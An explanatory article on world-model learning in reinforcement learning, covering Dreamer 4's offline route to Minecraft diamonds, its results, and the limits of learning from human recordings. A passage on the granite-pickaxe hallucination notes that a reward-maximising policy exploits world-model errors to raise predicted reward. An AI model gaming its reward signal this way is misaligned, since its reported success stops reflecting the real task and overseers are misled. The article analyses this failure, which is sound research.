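# Offline and online world-model learning: what policies trained on human recordings get wrong, and how real trials correct it

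## World models, policies and where their training data come from

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen in an environment, such as a video game or a kitchen with a robot in it, after a given action. Engineers build world models mainly so that a second network, the policy, can practise choosing actions using predictions instead of the real environment. In offline learning, the world model is trained on a fixed set of recordings, often of people. In online learning, the policy acts in the real environment as it learns, and the results are added to the training data. A policy trained offline may come to depend on predictions that nobody has checked against real outcomes.

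### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step, the environment is in some state. In Minecraft, a game of digging up materials and crafting them into tools, the state includes the terrain, the monsters and everything the player carries. The agent, which here is the program playing the game, takes an action, such as pressing a key or moving the mouse. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number that might be 1 when it picks up a diamond and 0 otherwise.

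The agent usually sees only part of the state, called the observation. A Minecraft player, for example, sees one screen and has to remember what is behind them or turn around to look. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is a network that assigns a probability to each available action, written π(a|s) for action a in state s.

Reinforcement learning scores a policy by the sum of its future rewards, giving distant rewards less weight. This sum, the discounted return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets γ to 0.997. At that setting, a reward 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts about a twentieth as much.

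The value function gives the discounted return an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there on. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Introduction* distinguishes reward, which indicates what is good immediately, from value, which indicates what is good in the long run. Holding an iron pickaxe may earn no reward in itself, but it has high value because the agent can mine diamonds next.

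### Practising on predictions

A world model predicts the next observation, and usually the reward, from the observations so far and a chosen action. The prediction is a probability distribution because the same action can have different outcomes. A player who turns around might find a river or a mountain, and a good model will sometimes produce one and sometimes the other.

Dreamer 3, the system in the 2023 paper by Hafner and colleagues, shows how a policy learns from such predictions. Training starts from a moment in stored experience. The policy picks an action, and the world model predicts the reward and the next state, in the form of a compact code that stands in for the full image. The policy picks its next action from that predicted state, and so on for 16 steps. The resulting sequence is a rollout. Sixteen steps is less than a second of Minecraft, so a further network, the critic,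 estimates the value V of the state where the rollout stops. In its simplest form the rollout's return is then

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁵r₁₆ + γ¹⁶V(s₁₆).

Dreamer 3 averages several estimates of this kind with different cut-off points. Training makes an action more likely if its return was higher than the critic's prediction and less likely if it was lower. This is called imagination training because nothing moves in the real environment during the process. It also takes little compute. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first Dreamer, points out that predicting compact codes instead of images allows thousands of rollouts in parallel.

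### What to do with a stack of recordings

There are three quite different ways to get a policy from a fixed dataset of human behaviour alone. One widely used dataset contains 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by contractors for OpenAI, with every keypress and mouse movement logged.

The simplest way to train a policy on recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains it to output whatever action the person took in the same situation. This needs no rewards or predictions of what an action will lead to, but it doesn't train the policy to do better than the people did. The policy is also prone to drift, because one mistake can carry it into situations absent from the recordings, where it hasn't learned how to avoid making more. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the worst case in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from fixed data. Even if every recorded action was right,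 a policy that errs with probability ε in the recorded situations can make a number of mistakes that grows with H²ε over H steps. With one error in 10,000 and a task of 1,000 steps, that comes to as many as 100 mistakes.

Offline reinforcement learning without a model uses the recorded rewards too. A common version trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For each recorded step, which led from s to a new state s′ with reward r, training pushes Q(s, a) towards

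r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The finished policy takes whichever action has the highest Q. Because values pass backwards from step to step, the method can splice together parts of different recordings. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and that could therefore manage onions and carrots without new practice. The trouble sits in the maximum. It covers every available action, including those that no recording contains, and the data do nothing to correct Q when it is wrong about them.

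The remaining option is to learn a world model from the recordings and then train a policy inside it by reinforcement learning. The world model learns what each action leads to, regardless of what the person was trying to achieve. Recordings of somebody building a house in Minecraft show how blocks break and what happens when a player opens a crafting table, even though they contain no diamonds. Danijar Hafner, the lead researcher on the Dreamer systems, argued on the podcast TalkRL that a model learns far more from each hour of recording by predicting the video than by predicting the keypresses, because a video frame contains much more to predict. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, adds that offline reinforcement learning is usually tied to one task, whereas one world model can serve many.

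Hafner called reinforcement learning in imagination the right way to do offline reinforcement learning, though he was judging his own method. It shares a problem with model-free methods. Levine and colleagues locate the core difficulty of all offline reinforcement learning in "what if" questions: to do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy has to act differently, and the recordings do not show what would happen then. Both approaches have to predict that outcome, model-free methods as a single number (the Q-value) and world models as a scene.

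The methods can also be combined. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained on the OpenAI recordings. It starts with a cloned policy and improves it by training in imagination, inside its world model.

### The online loop

Online world-model learning can start with almost no data, because it makes its own:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment for a while.
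2. The program adds every observation, action and reward to its store of experience.
3. It refits the world model to the enlarged store.
4. It retrains the policy on rollouts inside the refitted model, then returns to step 1.

The loop goes back to Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton described in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) and a few other papers from around that time. The program takes a step in the world, updates its model with the result, and then takes some number of imagined steps in the model. After each step, real or imagined, it uses the same learning rule to adjust its policy and value estimates.

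In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested how imagined steps affect learning in a small maze. The maze was a grid of 6 by 9 squares with walls, a start and a goal, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. He compared programs that took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for each real one. With 100, the program had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, learning was much slower. On the first trip, either program learns only the last move before the goal. After that, the program without a model extends its knowledge backwards by about one move per trip, while the program with a model uses imagined steps to work back almost to the start during the second trip.

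The loop also lets the program recover when the model goes out of date. In another experiment, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two of his three Dyna variants reliably found the longer path after about 800 more steps, but the third stayed stuck.

Dreamer 1 to 3 use the same loop as Dyna, with neural networks in place of tables. Dyna's policy also learns directly from real steps, whereas Dreamer's policy learns only from imagined ones and the real steps are added to the store. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input, Dreamer 1 averaged a score of 823 after 5 million real steps, while the best model-free competitor in the comparison needed 100 million to reach 786. Dreamer 2 applied the approach to Atari games. Dreamer 3 handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from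 scratch, with no human data. Every Dreamer 3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps.

At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, 100 million steps is about 58 days of play, much of it the flailing of a beginner.

### Why anyone gives up interaction

In a video game, those 58 days took some computing time, but on real hardware they would break robots. Hafner said on TalkRL that a half-trained policy on a humanoid will make the machine fall over, break itself and perhaps damage whatever is around it. Resetting is also harder outside a game. A game starts a new random world at the press of a button, but somebody has to take the dishes out again after each attempt at loading a dishwasher, and the robot needs many different kitchens to learn anything general. Rewards are harder to provide too. Minecraft logs when a player picks up a diamond, but a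 person or another program has to judge whether a towel is properly folded. Hafner and colleagues give safety, resets and the difficulty of providing rewards in real time as their reasons for working offline.

Learning by trial and error can be dangerous or slow in other fields too. Levine and colleagues rule out letting a partly trained policy treat patients. Yang mentions software agents, which would be practising on live user accounts with real money in them, and machine-learning engineering, where a single action (training a model) can take days. Hand-written simulators are the traditional alternative to real trials, and they work well for rigid objects of simple shape. They are much harder to build for drawers, keyboards and household objects in general, and policies trained in simulation often do poorly where it differs from the real world.

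Minecraft has none of these obstacles. Researchers who train a policy without interacting with the game are choosing to work under a robot's constraints, and they can still run the finished policy a thousand times and count its successes. This makes the game a good place to measure what offline training gets wrong, but a weaker guide to how serious those mistakes would be elsewhere.

Offline world-model learning uses a fixed set of recordings that people make of their own actions before training begins, so the policy's trials don't add to the data. Researchers fit the world model to the recordings, train the policy inside the model until they are satisfied, and only then let the policy act in the real environment. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft this way.

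A middle course is to return to the real environment only a few times. Researchers run the finished policy there, record what happens, fine-tune the world model on the recordings, and train the policy a little more in the improved model. These recordings are corrective data. Hafner told TalkRL that his team had tried a small number of such rounds with Dreamer 4, left them out of the paper, and found that they helped. He also called real interaction a big operational overhead that should be kept to the minimum necessary. For costly domains in general, Yang similarly recommends training mostly in the model, with occasional contact with the world, and compares this to Dyna. Dyna, however, starts with an untrained policy and corrects it after every step. With corrective data, the policy has already finished training in the model before it acts in the real environment, so it should break fewer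 things, but it will also have had plenty of time to learn habits that depend on the model's errors.

In Sutton's maze programs with the simplest learning rule, the model predicted that an untried action would earn nothing and leave the program where it was. He gave one of these programs a bonus for each action that grew with the square root of the time since the program had last tried it in the maze rather than in the model. The bonus eventually led the program to test actions it had neglected. When Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze that the programs had already learned, only the program with the bonus found it, because the others had no incentive to explore.

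When a world model is fitted to human recordings, nobody can test the actions that the recordings leave out, and the model doesn't mark their outcomes as unknown. It predicts an outcome for every action in the same plausible detail. When the policy inside Dreamer 4's world model tried to craft a pickaxe from a kind of rock that the real game does not accept, the model generated one, because no recorded player had ever tried it and failed. A policy trained to maximise reward will exploit such errors wherever they increase its predicted reward.

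## How Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds without playing the game

Dreamer 4 is the most complete example so far of a policy that learned a long task from recordings alone. Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in September 2025. Its policy never practised in the real Minecraft before the final test, where it found diamonds in 7 of 1,000 attempts.

Mining diamonds takes many steps. A player starts with bare hands and chops wood to make planks, sticks, a crafting table and then a wooden pickaxe. The player uses the wooden pickaxe to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and uses that to mine iron ore. A furnace turns the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, the first tool that can collect diamonds. Experienced players take 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to Hafner and colleagues. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues,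 2026) cites an OpenAI test in which players had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, and only 15% of attempts produced any diamonds.

### Recordings and rewards

OpenAI's contractors made the recordings, 2,541 hours in total, for VPT (Video PreTraining), an earlier project on the same game. The recordings include video, the players' actions, and a log of game events such as breaking a block of wood or crafting a tool. Hafner and colleagues chose 20 tasks on the way to a diamond, from "mine log" to "mine diamond", and assigned a reward wherever the event log showed that a player had completed one.

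Most of the footage has little to do with diamonds. Hafner told TalkRL that the players also build houses and elaborate bases, and play through the whole game. Ryu and colleagues later sorted 2,212 hours of the same recordings by the item the player was about to obtain. They found 153 hours of digging cobblestone, 126 of chopping wood and 68 of mining iron ore, but only 9.5 hours leading up to a diamond. Each crafting, placing and smelting step accounted for 2.7 to 12.3 hours.

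### Predicting the next frame

The first of three training phases builds the world model, which consists of two networks with a total of 2 billion parameters. The smaller network, the tokenizer, compresses images. It reduces a frame of 360 by 640 pixels, which holds almost 700,000 colour values, to 8,192 numbers that it can use to redraw the picture. It learns by redrawing frames with up to 90% of their patches missing. Compression can lose small details. Hafner recalled on TalkRL that an early version, which compressed images more, might redraw a stack of eight planks as seven.

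The larger network, called the dynamics model, is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It generates the next compressed frame from the compressed frames and actions of the last 9.6 seconds.

Dreamer 4's world model generates video frames by removing noise. During training, the network receives frames mixed with random noise and learns to recover the clean ones. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise, predicts the clean frame, moves a small way towards that prediction and repeats. Networks of this type, called diffusion models, typically need 64 or more steps for each image. At 64 steps, the basic version that Hafner and colleagues started from produced 0.8 frames a second on one high-end graphics chip. Cutting the number of steps to four made it about eleven times faster but ruined the images.

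Their solution, shortcut forcing, combines two ideas. One is to make the step size an input to the network, so that it can learn to take long steps accurately. It learns the smallest steps from the recordings in the usual way. For a step of any larger size d, the training target comes from the network itself, which takes two steps of size d/2 from the same starting point. If b′ and b″ are the directions of those two steps, the target direction for the single long step is

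(b′ + b″) / 2.

The long step should therefore end where the two shorter ones do. The network learns to double its step repeatedly in this way, until it can go from noise to image in one step.

The other idea, diffusion forcing, gives each frame in a training video its own noise level. The network learns to denoise a very noisy frame using fairly clean earlier ones, as it must do when generating a video. It has to generate one frame at a time because the policy picks a new action after each frame.

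With both ideas and a leaner transformer, the model needs four steps per frame and generates 21 frames a second on one chip, slightly faster than the game runs. Hafner and colleagues also trained the network to predict the clean frame, whereas many diffusion models predict the direction from noise to frame. That direction depends on the exact pattern of the noise, and small mistakes in predicting it build up over a long video. On a standard measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones, the full model scored 57 with this change and 124 without it.

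The model learns mostly from the video and needs surprisingly few recorded actions. In a side experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained on all the video but withheld most of the keypresses and mouse movements. They scored the accuracy of the predicted images on a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is one trained with all of them. Ten hours of actions gave 53%, and 100 hours gave 85%. This could be very useful for robotics, since video is plentiful and matching records of motor commands are not. The agent that found diamonds, however, was trained with the actions for all its recordings.

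### From predictor to player

In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues add a policy to the world model. They give the transformer extra inputs that specify the current task, such as "craft stone pickaxe", and attach small output networks called heads. The policy head learns by behaviour cloning to predict what the player did next, using only stretches of recording in which the player completed one of the 20 tasks. The reward head learns to predict the rewards derived from the event log. The world model cannot use the task inputs, which guards against it predicting a diamond merely because the agent has the task of getting one.

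At the end of this phase, Dreamer 4 is a behaviour-cloned agent with an unusually good model of the game. In the third phase, imagination training, Hafner and colleagues freeze the transformer so that training the policy can't alter the world model. They add a value head, equivalent to Dreamer 3's critic, and train only that and the policy head. Rollouts work much as in Dreamer 3, except that they start from moments in the human recordings.

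The value head learns to predict a return that training computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward and v_t is the value head's estimate. The factor c_t is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the estimate. At the final step there is no rollout left, so R_T is v_T.

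The discount factor γ is 0.997, as in Dreamer 3. At 20 actions a second, a reward one minute away keeps less than 3% of its value. A diamond 20 minutes away has almost no value when the player is chopping the first tree, so imagination training could not have discovered the route from trees to diamonds. Imagination training improved the policy at 20 shorter tasks, and the researchers supplied their order.

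The policy update uses the advantage, A = R − v, which is the gap between a return and the value head's estimate. Many methods change the policy more when the advantage is larger. Dreamer 4 uses a method called PMPO, which keeps only the sign. Training sorts the imagined steps into those with A ≥ 0 and those with A < 0, and minimises

½ × (average of ln π(a|s) where A < 0) − ½ × (average of ln π(a|s) where A ≥ 0),

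plus a KL penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. Actions that did better than expected become more likely and the others less so. Because the size of the advantage doesn't matter, a task with large returns cannot crowd out the other 19. The price is that an action that was barely better than expected gets the same push as one that completed the task.

### A thousand hours in the real game

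Hafner and colleagues evaluated each agent over 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each, starting every episode in a random world with an empty inventory. The agents saw only the screen and had to craft items as a person does, by dragging them around a grid with the mouse.

Dreamer 4 also received a fixed sequence of 25 prompts drawn from its 20 tasks. The sequence begins with mining ten logs and crafting twenty planks, continues through three pickaxes and a furnace, and ends with mining diamonds until time runs out. The prompts contain a good deal of knowledge about the game. For example, they specify eight cobblestones before the furnace, the number the recipe requires.

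The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stick | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, no tasks | 62.4 | 33.8 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning with tasks | 95.0 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
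| World model + cloning | 98.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 290 episodes and found a diamond in only 7 of them, about one in forty. In those 7, it took 20.7 minutes on average to find the diamond, close to the figure for experienced players, but that average excludes the episodes in which it found none.

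### Where the improvement came from

VPT was the strongest published Minecraft agent using a mouse and keyboard, and it also started from the contractors' recordings. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that OpenAI used them to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action between two successive frames. OpenAI then used this network to guess the actions in 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, about a hundred times as much video as Dreamer 4 had, and trained a policy to copy the guesses. Hafner and colleagues tested a version that OpenAI had further trained on early-game footage. It made sticks about half the time and never made a pickaxe. It picked up a little stone and iron by accident, from exploding monsters and treasure chests. A later version did get diamonds, after 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in the real game.

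Plain cloning on the contractors' recorded keypresses, without a world model or task prompts, was enough to beat VPT's offline agent. The cloned agent made a wooden pickaxe in 34% of episodes. It had about a hundredth of VPT's footage, but the actions were recorded and the footage was relevant. The "100 times less data" comparison is accurate, but it is weak evidence for the value of imagination.

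Task prompts affected the success rate for the stone pickaxe more than any other change in the study. Adding them to plain cloning raised that rate from 8.8% to 53.8%. For the cloned agent built on the world model, they raised the stone pickaxe rate from 38.4% to 89.4% and the iron pickaxe rate from 0.1% to 16.9%.

Starting from the world model mattered nearly as much. Two agents were trained to imitate the same players with the same task prompts. The one that started from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, while the one that started from a network already trained to predict the game did so in 16.9%. To test whether any large pretrained network would work as well, Hafner and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3, Google's model for images and text, to output actions. It reached 11.2%, although its original training used far more data and computing power. They conclude that a network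 learns things useful for acting when it is trained to predict video. The comparison is imperfect because their world model was trained specifically on Minecraft, while Gemma 3 was trained on a much broader range of data.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of imagination training. Both agents use the same transformer and learned from the same recordings, but only Dreamer 4's policy also practised inside the world model. Success rates for easy items didn't change much, since the cloned agent already obtained them almost every time. The success rate for the iron pickaxe rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, or from 169 episodes to 290, a gap far too large to be luck. Dreamer 4 was also faster, taking an average of 13.3 minutes to get an iron pickaxe in successful episodes, compared with 17.0 for the cloned agent.

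The diamonds are weaker evidence for imagination training than the iron pickaxes, although they got more attention. If the two agents were equally good at finding diamonds, there would still be about a 1 in 64 chance that the same agent found all seven.

### What the result shows, and its limits

Dreamer 4 shows that a policy can outperform a copy of its demonstrators without any new data from the environment. The policy still did worse than the demonstrators themselves, who find diamonds far more often and in a third of the time. Training in imagination may have taught it better ways to do the tasks, or mostly how to recover from the small errors that throw cloned policies off course. Either would raise the success rate, so the results don't show which happened.

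The policy was trained offline, but the researchers could track its success rates as they worked. Hafner told TalkRL that the team was close to its first diamond for about two months, and that the success rates in its plots rose a little every week. If those plots came from the real game, as the published ones do, the team got regular feedback from the game while it was still changing the method. Such tests are easy to run in Minecraft, but a robotics team would need real trials to get the same feedback.

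The world model's memory lasts only 9.6 seconds. If a player spends thirty seconds in a house and walks back out, Hafner said, the world outside will look different, because the model has to generate it again. The policy uses the same transformer and has the same short memory, which must make it hard to search a cave system without going in circles. Hafner and colleagues also report that the inventory items the model generates are sometimes unclear or change over time, which is a problem because nearly every step in the game depends on having the right items.

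None of the experiments isolates why so few iron pickaxes led to diamonds, but part of the reason is probably that diamonds are hidden. *EviCraft* (2026) tested agents built on language models, which don't learn from recordings of play and find diamonds much more often than Dreamer 4. When a group of lighter models had to rely on what they could perceive, they got an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but a diamond in only 32% to 40%. When they had access to the loaded state of the game world, they got a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs.

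### Successors and replications

Ryu and colleagues at MIT reported a much higher offline diamond rate in October 2026. Their system, Mirror, found diamonds in seven of 128 hour-long episodes (5.5%). It does no reinforcement learning offline and uses no rewards. A video model generates the next moments of play as a skilled player might produce them, and an inverse dynamics model, trained on the contractors' recordings, predicts which actions would produce those moments in the game.

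So the best offline result in this comparison comes from imitation. Ryu and colleagues take it as support for learning what to do from video and leaving the smaller problem of choosing keypresses to a separate network. That may be right, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters, against 2 billion in total for Dreamer 4, and was trained on internet video before any Minecraft. Mirror also has a program for choosing the next task, which reads the inventory directly and works backwards from the diamond to whatever is missing, while Dreamer 4 follows a fixed list. Ryu and colleagues could not copy Dreamer 4's procedure, because the Dreamer 4 paper doesn't explain how the agent decides that a task is finished. These results don't show whether practice in imagination would improve a system of Mirror's size.

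Dreamer 4 would be difficult to replicate exactly. Hafner told TalkRL that DeepMind would probably not release the code or the trained networks, and that his team probably had more chips per person than any other at the company. Training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips.

Other people have rebuilt parts of Dreamer 4. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes Diego Martì Monso, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu's open version of the Minecraft world model. The July 2026 release had no policy, and the cloning and imagination phases were still planned. *Dreamer-MC* is another open Minecraft model, with code for generating video but not for training an agent. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* goes through every phase, including imagination training, but its task is to catch a ball in a cup. None of these projects repeats the diamond result, which still rests on DeepMind's own runs.

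In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) largely followed Dreamer 4's world-model recipe to train a smaller model on 200 simulated control tasks instead of Minecraft. They found that the model's errors were concentrated in situations that the training data rarely covered.

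## What recorded human behaviour cannot show

On TalkRL in November 2025, Hafner described how Dreamer 4's world model generated a pickaxe from the wrong kind of rock. In Minecraft, every pickaxe is made by placing two sticks on the crafting grid, one above the other, with three pieces of wood, stone, iron, diamond or another valid material in a row across the top. The model's training recordings didn't show this pattern failing with the wrong rock, so when the policy tried it, the model extended the pattern of the recipes that work and generated a pickaxe.

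This is an anecdote. Hafner didn't name the rock, and the Dreamer 4 paper doesn't report how often such things happened or whether they hurt the policy in the real game. But the model's prediction was reasonable, and a person who had seen only the working recipes might well have made it too.

### Defining the gap

Let d(s, a) be the probability that, at any given step, a player is in state s and takes action a. It is the product of two factors:

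d(s, a) = d(s) × π_H(a|s)

Here d(s) is how often people reach state s, and π_H(a|s) is how often they choose action a once there. The counterfactual gap is the set of state-action pairs for which d(s, a) is zero, or so small that the recordings probably contain no example. On average, N recorded steps contain N × d(s, a) examples of a pair, so a pair belongs to the gap when this number is well below 1. The OpenAI recordings contain about 183 million steps, so something that players do once in ten billion steps is almost certainly missing from them.

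Either factor can be near zero. The rock pickaxe is missing from the recordings because of the state factor. People routinely drag items around the grid, but nobody had ever arranged that rock above two sticks.

Taken literally, the definition puts nearly everything in the gap. At each step, Dreamer 4's policy can press any combination of 23 keys and buttons and make any of 121 mouse movements. That gives about a billion possible actions, more than the number of steps in the recordings. Screens also hardly ever repeat exactly. Hafner said that when he plays inside the model, "everything I do is out of distribution", yet he has played for twenty minutes at a time and got reasonable images throughout.

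To be useful, the definition of coverage has to group states and actions by what matters to the outcome. Walking forward over grass, for example, counts as one case however the trees are arranged. With this grouping, Hafner judges coverage to be very good for walking and moving the camera, and less good for handling the inventory. But choosing the groups requires knowledge of the game. If nobody in the recordings tried to make a pickaxe from granite, the recordings can't show whether granite belongs with the rocks that make pickaxes.

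### Two worlds, one dataset

Suppose that the rock was granite. The argument that recordings alone can't settle what it does goes like this:

1. Imagine two versions of Minecraft that are identical except for one recipe. In the first version, three blocks of granite and two sticks make a pickaxe. In the second, they make nothing.
2. The recorded players behave the same way in both versions and never try the granite recipe.
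3. Any given set of recordings is therefore equally likely to come from either version.
4. A world model trained only on the recordings will come out the same in both cases.
5. Whatever that model predicts for the granite recipe, it will be wrong in at least one version.

The third step follows from the way the probability of a recording breaks down. If T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, a recording has probability

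d₀(s₀) × π_H(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π_H(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

where d₀ gives the probability of the starting state. The two versions differ only in the value of T for the granite recipe. Nobody used the recipe, so that value never appears in the product. A larger network or longer training can't recover it, and neither can more footage of players who avoid granite. Nor does it help the model to hedge. If it gives the pickaxe a probability of q, it is off by q in the version where the recipe fails and by 1 − q in the version where it works, so in one of them it is off by at least a half.

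Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion in a harder setting, where the demonstrator may know things the learner can't see. In their analysis, the outcomes of actions the demonstrator did not take are "free parameters", which can take any value without contradicting the data.

A world model could still be right about granite, but the argument proves that something other than the recordings would have to make it right.

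### What could fill the gap

One candidate assumption is that physics is smooth. If a robot has pushed a cup gently and pushed it hard, a model can predict the result of a medium push reasonably well. This is usually stated as a Lipschitz condition, under which changing the action by a distance x changes the outcome by at most L × x, for some fixed number L. The condition rules out worlds in which outcomes jump, so a recorded action limits what any nearby action can do. Huang and colleagues need an assumption of this sort to learn anything about untried actions on a continuous scale.

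Physical outcomes sometimes change abruptly. A gripper that reaches one centimetre further may knock a cup over. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes a way of predicting alternative outcomes that relies on the maxim that nature makes no leaps, and it lists sudden contacts between objects among the cases where the method fails.

A crafting recipe either works or doesn't, so similar materials can give different results. Expecting similar results may even have caused the mistake about granite, which looks a lot like the stone that does make pickaxes. The real rule is fairly arbitrary and can't be worked out from knowledge of rocks, since Minecraft accepts blackstone, a dark rock from the game's underworld, but rejects granite.

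They could look it up, however, because Minecraft wikis list every recipe, and somebody has surely tried granite in the many thousands of hours of gameplay on the web. Including this evidence partly answers the argument, since the two versions of the game would then produce different data. Hafner and colleagues name pretraining on general internet video as a promising next step. But the larger dataset will also have omissions, partly because people who edit videos tend to cut the dull failures. Nor is there a wiki that records what happens when a particular robot gripper pulls on a particular kitchen drawer.

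The best objection is to the second premise. Players dig up plenty of granite, so if it made pickaxes, they would know and some of them would use it. No player makes a pickaxe from granite in 2,541 hours of play, which is strong evidence that it doesn't work, and a thoughtful person watching the recordings could draw that conclusion.

World-model training does not use this clue. It adjusts the network to predict the next frame given the player's action, regardless of how likely the player was to take that action. In the formula above, the clue is in the π_H factors, while the world model learns only the T factors. Behaviour cloning does learn π_H, which is one reason to keep a later policy close to the cloned one.

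### Where generalisation works

Even so, Dreamer 4's world model handles many situations that nobody recorded. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it with a mouse and keyboard, starting from a given image and trying to complete a given task. The 16 tasks included digging a pit, building a three-by-three wall out of planks, riding a boat, and using crafting tables and furnaces. The player completed 14 of them, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, and 0 in another called Lucid. Oasis often failed at building because, after the player had placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that the player never made.

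This shows that the model follows a player's actions in new combinations, which earlier models mostly didn't. It shows little about the counterfactual gap, because the tasks that Hafner and colleagues describe are all ordinary things that Minecraft allows. A model in which every attempt succeeded could have got a perfect score. Testing the gap would mean attempting things the game doesn't allow, and they report no such test.

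In their second experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three Minecraft dimensions but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. Most of the game takes place there, among forests, deserts and oceans. The other two dimensions are the Nether, an underworld of red blocks and lava, and the End, a pale landscape with black towers. To keep the Overworld recordings separate from the rest, they dropped the long free-play recordings, in which players might have carried Nether blocks back to the Overworld, and sorted the remaining ones by the items that players had handled.

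They then tested the model's predictions in the Nether and the End, where its training data included video but no keypresses. They used two standard measures of image accuracy, PSNR, which compares individual pixels, and SSIM, which compares local structure such as edges. The model scored 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM, on the same scale as in their test with most of the actions withheld, where a model trained with all the actions scores 100%. It needed the video, since an earlier model trained without any Nether footage generated the Nether poorly.

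Hafner said the result surprised him. Some regularities carried over: turning the mouse turns the view in every dimension, and walking forward brings things closer. In the test, the model predicted 16 frames (0.8 seconds) at a time, which is long enough to show whether the view turns correctly but too short to show most consequences of a decision.

Recordings can mislead a model about a rule when they leave out its exceptions. In Minecraft, a player who clicks on a bed at night in the Overworld goes to sleep, but in the Nether the bed explodes. A model that had seen players use beds only in the Overworld would reasonably predict that they can sleep in the Nether too. The better a model is at finding general patterns, the more confidently it will make this kind of mistake. An average error over thousands of ordinary frames would hardly show it.

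Models trained on human recordings can have trouble even with ordinary physics. Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, trained two versions of a small model on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. One version learned only from human demonstrations, drawn from a set of 206. For the other, Pandya returned to every fourth recorded state, added random noise to the next eight actions, and simulated the outcome. Half of that version's prediction training came from these simulated branches.

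Both versions predicted the outcomes of recorded actions almost equally well on demonstrations they had not seen, with normalised errors of 0.011 and 0.012. Pandya then fed them random actions for ten steps. The typical error in the block's position was 14.8 pixels for the version trained on demonstrations alone and 7.1 pixels for the version with branches. The normalised block errors were 0.025 and 0.007. Assuming that the agent had done nothing would have given an error of 0.023, so the demonstration-only model was slightly less accurate on random actions than that assumption.

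The model is tiny and receives the block's position directly, and the branches added new states as well as new actions, so the numbers may not carry over to a model like Dreamer 4. The experiment still shows the gap and why ordinary testing can miss it. Researchers usually test a model on recordings held back from training, which leave out the same things as the training recordings because the same people made them.

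### Why the gap is not random

Hafner, discussing medical uses of world models on TalkRL, guessed that doctors have never prescribed many treatments for certain conditions because they know the treatments would be a bad idea. If so, the records contain no examples of those treatments failing. Minecraft players likewise don't try recipes they know to be useless, and a person teaching a robot to load a dishwasher doesn't deliberately drop a plate.

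Statisticians who estimate the effects of treatments from patient records face the same problem. They require overlap, also called positivity: among patients who are alike in the ways that matter, each treatment must have some chance of being used. For treatment A and patient characteristics L, this means

P(A = a | L = l) > 0

for every treatment a and every combination of characteristics l that occurs. Where the condition fails, as *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* explains, the estimate has to extrapolate beyond the data.

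*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes two ways for overlap to fail. With random non-positivity, a group could have received a treatment but happens not to have received it in the data. With deterministic non-positivity, the group could not have received it. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs. Under the guidelines it cites, doctors generally do not give these drugs to patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, so a hospital could double its records and still have no such cases.

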